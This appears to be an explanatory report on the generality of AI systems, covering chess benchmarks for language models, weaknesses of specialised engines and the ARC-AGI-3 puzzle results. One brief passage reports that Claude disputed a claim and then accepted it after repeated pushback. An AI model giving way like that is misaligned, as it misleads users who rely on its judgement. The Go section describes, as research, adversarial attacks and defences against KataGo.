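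Models receive the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of text that lists the pieces row by row, and can write up to a million tokens, or word fragments, before answering. Only the best move counts, which makes the test stricter than a game in one respect, because a player who always chose the second-best move might win many games but would score zero.

When Epoch published the test on 10 December 2025, the best model scored under 40%. Epoch also gave five experienced players 20 puzzles each, which they solved alone and without an engine. Players with US Chess Federation ratings of 2400 and 2035 both solved 75%. One with a rating of 2265 solved 50%, one with 1700 solved 47%, and one with an online rating of 2000 solved 40%. The players' scores don't follow their ratings closely, which is unsurprising because a player who could solve 60% of such puzzles in the long run would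 often get 50% or 70% on a set of 20.

Models scored 5.4 points lower on the puzzles the players attempted than on the full set, so those puzzles were slightly harder than average. The best model of December 2025 was therefore probably a little weaker on them than the weakest of the five players. All five were much stronger than the average chess player, so people in general would not necessarily have beaten the model.

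Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, approved the test in October 2026 but found that several configurations of Claude frequently used up their tokens without submitting an answer. It recommended reporting those failures separately from wrong moves. It also found that token budgets had varied within a single version of the benchmark.

Epoch released version 2 on 14 October. It shows a model how many tokens remain, and prompts it to continue if its reply is cut off or to move immediately if the token budget runs out. It also extracts answers with a simple text match instead of a language model. Epoch re-ran every model it could and found the scores broadly similar to those from version 1, though not exactly comparable. Epoch can't verify which version of Stockfish chose the correct answers, but this probably matters little for positions that have one clearly best move.

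### How the setup changes the result

*LLM CHESS* gives the clearest evidence on how setup affects results, because Kolasani and colleagues kept the model and opponent fixed and changed only how the model received information. They tested two models at low reasoning effort, running 30 games in each condition against an opponent that played random moves. The scores below count a draw as half a win.

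| Setup | o4-mini | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: model asks for the board and legal moves | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| Prompt includes the board and legal moves | 96.7% | 71.7% |
| Standard, with the board in FEN | 95.0% | 63.3% |
| FEN, with no list of legal moves | 86.7% | 36.7% |
| Standard, with a list of previous moves | 76.7% | 75.0% |

Putting the board and legal moves in the prompt raised o4-mini's score by 23 points, although the model could already request this information. Switching the board to FEN raised its score by almost as much but made practically no difference to Grok 3 Mini. With the board in FEN, removing the legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score by 27 points. Differences of a few points are meaningless with only 30 games, but these three are large, and no single setup was best for both models. A ranking of models by chess skill therefore partly reflects how well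 each model suits the evaluators' chosen format.

The amount of reasoning can matter even more. In the Lichess-based ranking, Gemini 3 Flash is rated 328 at its minimal reasoning setting, 649 at low, 1866 at medium and 1755 at high. The gap of about 1,200 points between low and medium is larger than the gap between o3 and Gemini 4 Carbon. But more reasoning doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 rose from 103 with no reasoning to 523 at low effort, and was rated slightly lower at each of the three higher settings.

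Newer models also play better without any written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, reports a test in which models had to answer 900 chess puzzles immediately, using a different set from Epoch's. GPT-5.5 solved 34% and GPT-6 Astra solved 78%. The two models had different instructions, but that is unlikely to explain a 44-point gap. At least part of Astra's advantage in chess seems to come from what it can do without written reasoning.

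Limits on time and tokens penalise models that reason for a long time. The ten-minute limit in *LLM CHESS* turned slow replies into losses, and *Chess Puzzles* version 1 gave no credit when a model ran out of tokens. Such limits are defensible, since human tournaments use clocks too, but they can give a model that plays well a low score because it thinks for too long.

Access to an engine would make all of these differences irrelevant, and *LLM CHESS*, Kaggle and *Chess Puzzles* all rule it out. A model with a programming environment could also write its own chess engine and play that engine's moves, which would demonstrate skill at programming more than at chess. Sometimes the engine is less visible. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the language model Queen has a rating of 2697 with part of a chess engine built into it and 514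 without.

### The size of the specialist gap

No published rating pool contains both Stockfish and the current language models, so the gap between them can only be estimated roughly. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (25th July)* lists Stockfish 18 at 3827 in Chess324, a variant with altered starting positions. Subtracting each model's estimated FIDE rating from that figure gives a gap of about 1,700 points for Gemini 4 Carbon, 2,050 for GPT-6 Astra and 2,200 for Claude Fable 5.2. These gaps could easily be wrong by several hundred points, since Stockfish 17.1's rating differs by almost 300 points between CCRL lists.

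Despite the error in the estimated gap, there is no serious doubt that Stockfish would beat Gemini 4 Carbon. Even if the gap were only 1,300 rating points, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about one point in 1,800 games. At 1,700, it would score about one in 18,000. Nobody has checked the formula over that many games, and it may not hold exactly for such large gaps.

The gap between language models and engines has narrowed a good deal since 2025. In the Lichess-based ranking, the top rating among reasoning models rose by about 900 points from o3 in April 2025 to Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026. Engines improved much less. The Stockfish developers report that version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18, which had gained up to 46 over version 17.

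Most of the rise in the top model rating came before March 2026, though. Gemini 4 Carbon is only 65 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, well within the margin of error. Companies that were behind, such as OpenAI, have made larger gains recently. OpenAI's highest-rated reasoning model in March was still GPT-5.1, at 1430, and GPT-6 Astra reached 1996 in September. If the best model gained another 900 points, it would still be about 800 behind Stockfish 18 and would score roughly one point per hundred games against it.

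## Do language models work out new chess positions or recall old ones?

A rating shows how well a model plays chess but not how it finds its moves. Comparing its play in common and rare positions can help answer that. Databases of recorded games show how often a position has occurred, and an engine can grade any move, even in a position nobody has ever reached. A model that mostly recalls moves should play worse as positions become rarer, while one that works them out should be much less affected, provided the rare positions aren't also harder.

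Unfamiliar positions are easy to find, since chess has roughly 10^43 possible positions. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) generated 50 games from Stockfish's preferred moves and looked up every position in a database of over 2.7 million games between strong players. Most early positions were in the database, but the share found there fell quickly and was lowest around move 30.

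### Common openings, random openings and scattered pieces

The researchers then built three sets of 500 positions:

- Common openings each occur at least 1,000 times in the database.
- Random openings come from ten random legal moves by each side. They are absent from the database but keep many ordinary features, such as typical pawn structures.
- Scattered positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Many could never arise in a real game.

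Each model received a position as a line of FEN text and had to name the best move without using tools. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 with as little reasoning as each allowed, and GPT-5 again with moderate reasoning. Stockfish graded each move by its centipawn loss, the value the move gives away in hundredths of a pawn:

Loss = min(max(0, evaluation before − evaluation after), 1000)

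Both evaluations are from the point of view of the player making the move. The best move has a loss of 0, a move with a loss under 10 is practically as good, and a move with a loss well over 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000.

The study works through one position from each set. The common opening is the Ruy López, with Black to move. GPT-4o and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning both chose a standard pawn move that loses 13. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning chose an older standard reply that loses 43. GPT-3.5 tried to put its queen on a square occupied by its own bishop.

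In the random opening, White is ahead by about three pawns. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 captured a knight with no loss in evaluation, but with minimal reasoning it attempted an illegal capture. GPT-4o's move lost 31 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). GPT-3.5 made a pawn advance that loses a piece, lowering White's evaluation by 713 centipawns, from +3.38 to about −3.75.

In the scattered position, White is in check but has a pawn one step from becoming a queen. Moving the king to the right square keeps White ahead, with an evaluation of +3.24 pawns. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning all gave illegal moves, two of which left the king in check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning found a legal capture, but it lets Black stop the pawn and lowers White's evaluation to about −6.68, a loss of 992 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A program choosing legal moves at random picked the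 same capture.

### How play changes with familiarity

The table gives the share of illegal moves, followed by the average loss.

| Model | Common openings | Random openings | Scattered positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% / 648 | 82.4% / 893 | 95.8% / 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% / 175 | 28.0% / 514 | 67.6% / 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% / 56 | 21.0% / 441 | 65.0% / 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% / 9 | 0% / 70 | 12.4% / 287 |
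| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% / 14 | 8.2% / 207 | 51.6% / 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% / 35 | 17.0% / 434 | 72.0% / 830 |

Models gave each move twice, as a pair of squares and in standard chess notation. The GPT rows use the squares, and the other two rows use the notation. For the GPT models at their lowest settings, the choice of format shifts the overall illegal-move rate by four to six points but doesn't change the pattern. Claude's last figure is somewhat unfair because 200 of its 500 answers hit a length limit. Without those answers, its illegal-move rate is 54.3%.

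Every model did worse as positions became less familiar. In scattered positions, the GPT models without reasoning played no better than random even when their moves were legal. But the scattered positions are probably also harder. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine that learned by playing itself, never made an illegal move, yet its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 across the three sets. Leela had little practice at scattered positions either, so its results don't show how much of the loss came from difficulty and how much from unfamiliarity.

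The scattered positions also differ in how often the player to move is in check, which is 54% of the time, compared with 0.4% in the common openings. A player in check has to deal with it immediately, and positions with a check account for 57% to 97% of each model's illegal moves in the scattered set. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of scattered positions with a check and only 0.9% of those without, so its remaining difficulty with the rules was almost entirely in handling check. Even without check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate rose from 32.7% in random openings to 51.7% in scattered positions, so unfamiliarity mattered for that model too.

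Newer models improved mostly in familiar positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the average loss fell by 70% in common openings, 11% in random openings and 6% in scattered positions. Pleiss and colleagues infer that successive generations are bringing smaller gains in generalisation. However, these figures are for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and moderate reasoning cut its loss in scattered positions by about 65%.

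They also argue that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because it reduced the loss by 22.5% per 1,000 tokens in common openings but only 3.8% in scattered positions. This measure can't support that conclusion, because GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on each common opening and 17,000 on each scattered position. Even perfect play in the scattered positions would have reduced the loss by only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens (100% divided by 17). Measured in centipawns, reasoning reduced the loss most in the scattered positions, by about 550 per move, compared with 46 in common openings.

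### Illegal moves and board tracking

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their most robust evidence, since the rules are the same in every position. They expect a person who knows the rules to slow down in a strange position but not to break the rules more often. In an experiment they cite, experts and novices detected checks with error rates below 1%, whether the pieces appeared as familiar symbols or unfamiliar letters. But detecting checks was a much simpler task than choosing a move on a scattered board.

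A player can make an illegal move by losing track of the pieces during a game or by misapplying the rules to a board they can see. Only the second error was possible here, because the prompt contained the whole position. A test of tracking would supply only the moves. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) takes this approach, training models to give the complete state of the game after every move. It also describes an earlier benchmark in which language models had to rebuild the final board from a list of moves.

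Models also have trouble recognising when a position itself breaks the rules. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave models 500 illegal positions and told them to check each one before evaluating it. Depending on the model, they rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of the positions.

*ChessBench* (2026), an informal note that Claude wrote, hosted on a York University website, argues that language models play chess weakly because they don't maintain an adequate internal model of the board. It draws on results from the benchmark of the same name, which rates language models at chess. According to the blogger jonathan (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, Claude at first disputed the underlying claim and accepted it after repeated pushback, so its agreement adds little support.

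The benchmark's coherence score multiplies the share of moves that are legal by the share of games with no illegal moves. GPT-5.4 had the highest score in the July 2026 results, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest chess rating, 1149, which was 120 points above GPT-5.4's. This fits poorly with the note's claim that illegal moves cause weak play.

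The note's main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. But 27% of its moves were still illegal when it only had to copy one from the list, which suggests a problem with following instructions or formatting answers. The 8% is also suspiciously low, since every version of Claude Opus made legal moves at least 85% of the time in the Lichess-based ranking, where models see the board but get no such list. The benchmark's setup probably explains much of the difference.

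In games that Kolasani and colleagues ran against a random opponent, models could normally request a list of legal moves. Without the list, Grok 3 Mini scored lower, but o4-mini scored higher. Models still made bad moves when the list was available. GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its turns, meaning that its move cut its estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. The rate for o4-mini was 11.2% at low reasoning effort and 4.2% at medium.

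### Four explanations and their remedies

Weak play in unfamiliar positions could come from too little practice, misreading the board, too little search, or a poor ability to transfer knowledge. A different remedy would help in each case.

If models lack practice, training them on similar positions should help. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained versions of a tiny chess-only language model on different material and tested them on checkmate puzzles. The version trained on 13.3 million other puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time and found the best move 82% of the time. The version trained on about 55,000 positions from Stockfish's games made legal moves 28.3% of the time and found the best move 2% of the time. Tang attributes the difference in legal moves mainly to the kind of position each version was trained on, but the puzzle-trained version was also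 trained on over 240 times as many positions.

Training on chess can also teach a model rules that it applies well beyond the positions it has seen. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a larger chess-only model with the same basic design as a language model. It consistently chose legal moves in situations very different from its training data, so illegal moves are not an inevitable result of the design.

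If models misread the board, a clearer format or a rule-checker should help. Pleiss and colleagues tested only FEN, a text notation for chess positions, and they acknowledge that the unusual strings for scattered positions may break into fragments that models have rarely seen. Tang found that RedPajama, a small general-purpose model, produced a legal move within ten independent attempts in 50.8% of puzzle positions. When a program rejected illegal moves and explained why, that share rose to 95.3%, but the model still found the best move in only 21% of positions.

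If models search too little, more reasoning should help, and it produced the largest improvement in the study by Pleiss and colleagues. Some of that improvement may come from models using written reasoning to work out where the pieces stand. But reasoning also improved the choice among legal moves. In random openings, the average loss from GPT-5's legal moves fell from 292 with minimal reasoning to 70 with moderate reasoning.

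If the models transferred poorly, a large drop would remain even after all these remedies. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's legal moves still lost 186 in scattered positions, compared with 9 in common openings. It is unclear how much of this drop reflects poor transfer, because the positions differ in difficulty and no people attempted them. Strong human players also rely on familiar patterns, so they might play much worse in scattered positions too.

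The evidence therefore suggests that models play worse in unfamiliar positions mainly because they do too little computation before answering, and probably also because they lack practice. It doesn't establish a generality gap, which would require showing that people's play falls less than models' play does. Epoch AI tested people on its chess puzzles, but all the positions were new, so the results can't show how much worse anyone plays in unfamiliar positions than in familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues propose better tests, including a human baseline, a version in which models choose from a complete list of legal moves, and rare but reachable positions matched for material and number of legal moves.

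The newest model they tested is Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which they ran without extended reasoning. Later models look better on related tests. GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.5 at chess puzzles without written reasoning, so answering immediately is less of a handicap than it was. In the Lichess-based ranking, 99.8% of Gemini 4 Carbon's moves and 98.2% of Claude Fable 5.2's were legal on the first attempt. Even at 98.2%, about half of all 40-move games would include an illegal attempt if the errors were independent. The pattern has probably weakened, but these results can't show whether it has disappeared, because ordinary games contain few positions as strange as the scattered ones.

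## What happens to a specialised system when its task changes?

Pleiss and colleagues found that language models play chess worse in unfamiliar positions, but specialised systems also do worse when their task changes. A specialised system can usually handle an unusual position under the same rules, though some failures are severe. New rules generally require new code and new training. The system cannot take a completely different kind of task as input.

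### Fortresses in chess

In chess, a fortress is a position in which the weaker side has arranged its pieces so that the stronger side can't break through. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes one in which White's extra rooks are useless because Black can just move the king back and forth. The game is an obvious draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White because White has extra pieces. The draw comes only from the rule that ends a game after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, which is usually too far ahead for Stockfish's search to reach.

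Fortresses sometimes decide real games between engines. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela Chess Zero built a fortress from a lost position and drew with Stockfish. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish evaluated its advantage at seven pawns. Its evaluation stayed above three pawns for over 100 moves, a level that normally leads to a win about 99% of the time.

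Training a chess program on positions that confuse it helps it solve those positions and variations on them, but few others. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, on 53 fortresses and similar puzzles that people had collected or composed to confuse engines. A version from a short training run solved under 4% of them. When the researchers started half of its practice games from difficult puzzles, including these 53, it solved 96% without being given the solutions. They also trained it on 36 of the puzzles and tested it on the other 17. It solved 15 of the 17 when they were variations on puzzles it had practised, but only 2 when they were variations on a different puzzle.

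The 4% figure understates what engines can do. A fully trained AlphaZero with a much longer search solved 45%, and Stockfish 15 solved 57% with 20 minutes per move. Zahavy and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that people can solve most such puzzles.

The weakness persists partly because Stockfish loses so few games to it. According to a reply to the Stockfish essay, changes to the program have to pass a series of self-play games, and detecting fortresses hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra complexity.

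### Adversaries in Go

Superhuman Go programs have a weakness that can make them lose games. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing itself. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. While planning, the adversary could check how KataGo's network would reply.

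The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then blocked early passes and trained another adversary, which exploited a different weakness. This adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring, a danger KataGo failed to recognise in time.

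This adversary won over 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person. At 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72%. Even amateurs could beat the adversary, so it was not good at Go in general. Human experts learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first was already in place, as KataGo's developer had added ring positions to a small fraction of its practice games. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of alternately retraining KataGo against an adversary and training a new adversary against KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program with a different network design, a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. They then trained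 new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added (December 2023) | gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions added (December 2023) | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions added (May 2024) | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the final adversary | ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separate adversary | ring | 512 | 81% |
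| Different network design | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

KataGo with the added positions never lost to the original adversary, and more search often helped against new ones. The 81% in the table fell to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the 65% fell to 27% at 65,536 positions. But a defence against one ring often failed against a slightly different ring, even though people find the variants about equally easy to handle. Because changing the network design didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play training, in which a program may rarely meet positions that its own play doesn't lead to.

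This looks like a generality gap in a specialised system. Amateurs need only a brief explanation to defend against the ring, while KataGo has far more practice at Go and still loses to new versions of it. But the comparison is slightly unfair, because nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a person, and a person who kept losing in the same way would start to play differently.

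### When the rules change

AlphaZero used the same method to master chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from random play (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, the leading shogi program after under two hours, and an earlier DeepMind program at Go after eight hours. Training was this fast because 5,000 specialised processors were generating practice games. The researchers kept nearly all the settings the same, but they had to supply each game's rules and a way to encode its board and moves as numbers.

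The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess or shogi can't play Go well. AlphaZero's generality is therefore in its training method, which can produce a strong player of any of the three games, rather than in the trained networks.

Even small changes to the rules can change what good play is. Tomašev, Paquet and Kramnik (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess and found that the value of the pieces differed between variants. They wanted near-optimal play in each variant, so their results don't show how badly a network trained on ordinary chess would have played them.

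In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance drops when an Atari video game is altered. Each program had trained on one game, and the researchers then gave it an altered version, usually an easier one, without retraining it. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the altered version stops all the cars. The researchers compared the programs with people who had practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes.

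People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the best of the standard programs, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them. Earlier research on Pong, a simple tennis game, had found one reason for such failures. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so programs had learned to judge the ball's position from the paddle's. They did worse when the opponent stopped moving, although that should make no difference to a player who watches the ball.

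This is better evidence of a generality gap than most studies offer, because people and programs faced the same change. But it probably exaggerates the size of the gap. The researchers chose alterations they expected to hurt most of the programs but not the people. People also played the altered version last, after more practice, and they had more room to improve because they had only minutes of experience.

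Chess at odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, is a milder change. The moves stay the same, but the engine starts from a losing position and has to win by giving its opponent chances to make mistakes. The developers of Leela Chess Zero first tried ordinary networks with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume a weaker opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play got worse as more pieces were removed, especially bishops, which the network seemed to treat as if they were still on the board.

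The remedy was more training. Leela Chess Zero (2024) describes adapting a network using games at knight odds against an engine that imitated strong human players. Other contributors later trained a network for queen odds. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the networks trained for specific odds were much stronger than ordinary networks using the contempt setting. Some of the skill carried over between handicaps. Leela Chess Zero (2026) reports that a version giving up its queen in return for a knight used a network trained for rook odds, yet scored over 86% in its first 300 or so fast games against strong titled players.

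### When the task is something else

Like Stockfish, a chess network such as Leela's can't accept a request to write a letter. It takes a board position as input and outputs only move probabilities and the chances of a win, draw or loss.

Stockfish, a chess engine, can't receive a request to write a letter, so its performance on that task is undefined, and evaluators have to decide how to score it. If they leave out tasks that a system can't receive, Stockfish's performance will look perfectly even, because chess is the only task left. If they score those tasks as zero, its performance falls further outside its specialism than any language model's. Zero is the sensible score for measuring breadth, since a user who needs a letter gets nothing whether the system fails at the task or can't receive it. But it would be misleading to call that zero a failure to generalise, because Stockfish's chess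 ability was never applied to the task.

### Queen, a chess network joined to a language model

One way to let a specialised system handle other requests is to connect it to a system that can. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, Princeton, October 2026) introduces Queen, which chooses a chess move and explains it in English. Queen is built from a Leela Chess Zero network and SmolLM3-3B, a small general-purpose language model. The Leela network converts a position into a set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and extra layers let the language model use those numbers as it writes.

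The researchers trained Queen in three stages:

- **Reading the board.** The model answered questions about positions, such as which pieces stood on a given file or which moves would be legal after a given sequence. This stage changed only the bridge and some new chess vocabulary, leaving both original networks as they were.
- **Copying explanations.** The model learned from about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.
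- **Looking ahead.** Over seven rounds, the model proposed three moves in each position and explained the position after each one. Another language model merged the three explanations into one for the original position. The researchers discarded the result if Stockfish judged its line of play to be worse than the model's original line, and trained the model on the rest.

Novaknown gives the Leela network alone a rating of 2987. It subtracted 514 from Queen's rating of 2697 and concluded that removing the network lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points. The paper doesn't support that subtraction, because the 2697 and the 514 come from different stages of training.

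| System | Stage | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leela network alone | | 2987 |
| Queen | after the seven rounds | 2697 |
| Queen | before the seven rounds | 1782 |
| Version without the Leela network | before the seven rounds | 514 |
| Version without the board questions | before the seven rounds | 514 |

The fair comparison is between the ratings of 1782 and 514, but 514 is the rating the procedure gives any player who loses every game, rather than a real measurement. The weakest opponent was rated 1978, so a player rated 1000 would expect only about 0.03 points from the 32 games and would almost certainly get 514 too. Nobody put the version without Leela through the seven rounds, so how much it would have improved is unknown.

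A set of 1,000 tactical puzzles gives a clearer comparison. Before the seven rounds, Queen's first move avoided a serious mistake in 73.9% of the puzzles. The figure was 9.7% for the version without the Leela network and 1.3% for the version that kept the network but skipped the board questions. The chess network was evidently little use until the language model had learned to interpret it.

Most of Queen's chess skill therefore seems to come from Leela, with help from Stockfish, which corrected and filtered the training material. GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations were less important. When the researchers replaced them with explanations generated from Stockfish's old handwritten scoring rules, Queen was stronger at every stage they reported.

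Queen chose a different move from Leela in 538 of 1,000 positions, which Bhaskar and colleagues take as evidence that it does more than repeat Leela's moves. They selected positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, where a player can differ from Leela and still play almost as well. The result therefore shows that Queen isn't simply copying Leela, but it doesn't show that Queen has chess knowledge of its own. If the ratings are accurate, the Leela network alone is 290 points stronger and would score about 84% against Queen, so some of its skill was lost when it was joined to the rest of Queen. The difference is uncertain because Queen's rating rests on only 32 games.

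The join made the chess network more general in one respect, because it can now contribute to explanations as well as moves. The explanations are weaker than the moves, however. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, scored Queen's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess ideas and its own explanations 3.61.

It is less clear whether Queen is more general than SmolLM3. Queen plays far better chess, but the later training stages changed the language model, using 150,000 or more chess explanations per round. It may have become worse at other tasks, such as writing letters, but all the reported tests are about chess. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest using the same method for robotics and computer use. Each new field would need its own expert network, questions that teach the language model to read that network, and a way to check results that is as reliable as Stockfish. If the rules of chess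 changed, someone would have to retrain the Leela network before Queen could adapt.

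## How do language models perform on other tasks they were not trained for?

Unlike a chess engine, a language model can attempt almost any task, so its performance on unfamiliar tasks is what matters. The evidence from 2026 covers newly invented puzzle games, commercial games, and office and research work. Developers don't publish lists of the tasks they train on, so it takes some judgement to decide which of these are outside a model's training focus. The table orders them roughly from furthest from that focus to nearest.

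| Task | Likely position | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, March 2026 | outside | high | new format, secret test games |
| Earthborne Rangers, July 2026 | outside | fairly high | obscure game that companies had little reason to train on |
| Slay the Spire 2 | outside, with a well-known relative | moderate | new sequel to a popular game |
| ARC-AGI-3, November 2026 | uncertain | low | developers had had months to train on similar games |
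| Inventing new machine-learning methods | partly inside | low | companies want this ability, but it is hard to practise |
| Office and freelance work | partly inside | low | companies train heavily on coding, less clearly on design |

### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

ARC-AGI-3 is the third benchmark based on Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficient learning. It consists of 135 small games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how the foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built and scored the games.

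The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and makes one move per turn. Depending on the game, a move means pressing one of five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, notice that a shape moves, push the shape against other objects and guess from the results what would end the level. The easy first level introduces the basic controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics.

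The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures, conventions such as green for "go", and any resemblance to existing video games. They also checked that the games differed. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. A player making random moves should almost never win, except on the opening levels.

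The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics. Half of them are for a public competition, and the other half are for officially scoring language models.

Each level's score depends on how many moves the model needed compared with people:

Level score = min(1.15, human moves / model's moves)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first try. A model that needs twice as many moves as that scores 25% on the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Only moves count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, and level 3 three times as much. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

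Suppose a game has five levels. A model matches the human move count on the first three, takes twice as many moves as the human on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. A model that finished every level but wasted many moves could get the same score.

The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but it kept only games in which at least two of ten testers from the public completed every level. The human figure for a level also leaves out everyone who failed it. A typical tester would therefore score below 100%, so a model that reaches 100% has done better than an ordinary newcomer.

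### From under 1% to 100%

In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5% on this test. Untrained people completed games in which the leading models made almost no progress, even though the same models could write working software. This was a clear sign of a generality gap. By November the gap had closed on at least one of the test's two setups.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
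|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figure for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the standard score for Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). It is less certain that the 97.7% belongs in the last column, because ARC Prize's *Results* lists it without naming the setup. However, the same list reports the adapted score for GPT-6 Astra.

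The two setups differ in what a model remembers. In the standard setup, a model keeps the notes it writes in its replies but loses its hidden reasoning after every move. The adapted setup uses the developer's memory features, which preserve the hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. OpenAI argued for these features in July, when it reported that two settings had tripled its ARC-AGI-3 scores. According to the technology news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons need a standard approach without provider-specific settings.

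ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for both the adapted and standard setups, and the setup made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the adapted setup, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including none. On the standard setup, it scored 62.7% at the highest setting, 17.5% at low and, oddly, 35.2% with no reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. On the standard setup alone, the score still rose about eightfold in two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

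The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people playing these games remember what they tried and why. Nobody has tested people who keep only their notes after each move. With the adapted setup and the most reasoning, Astra beat the human figure on 96% of levels and used about half as many moves on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even once they could win. The standard setup is still useful for comparing developers and for estimating how a model would do in a product that doesn't preserve its reasoning.

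### Wider ability or a familiar target?

The foundation worried that developers would train for the test because it believes this happened with the first two ARC benchmarks. Those puzzles represent colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's numbers for green (3) and magenta (6), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. It also describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, until millions of examples covered most of what the test might contain.

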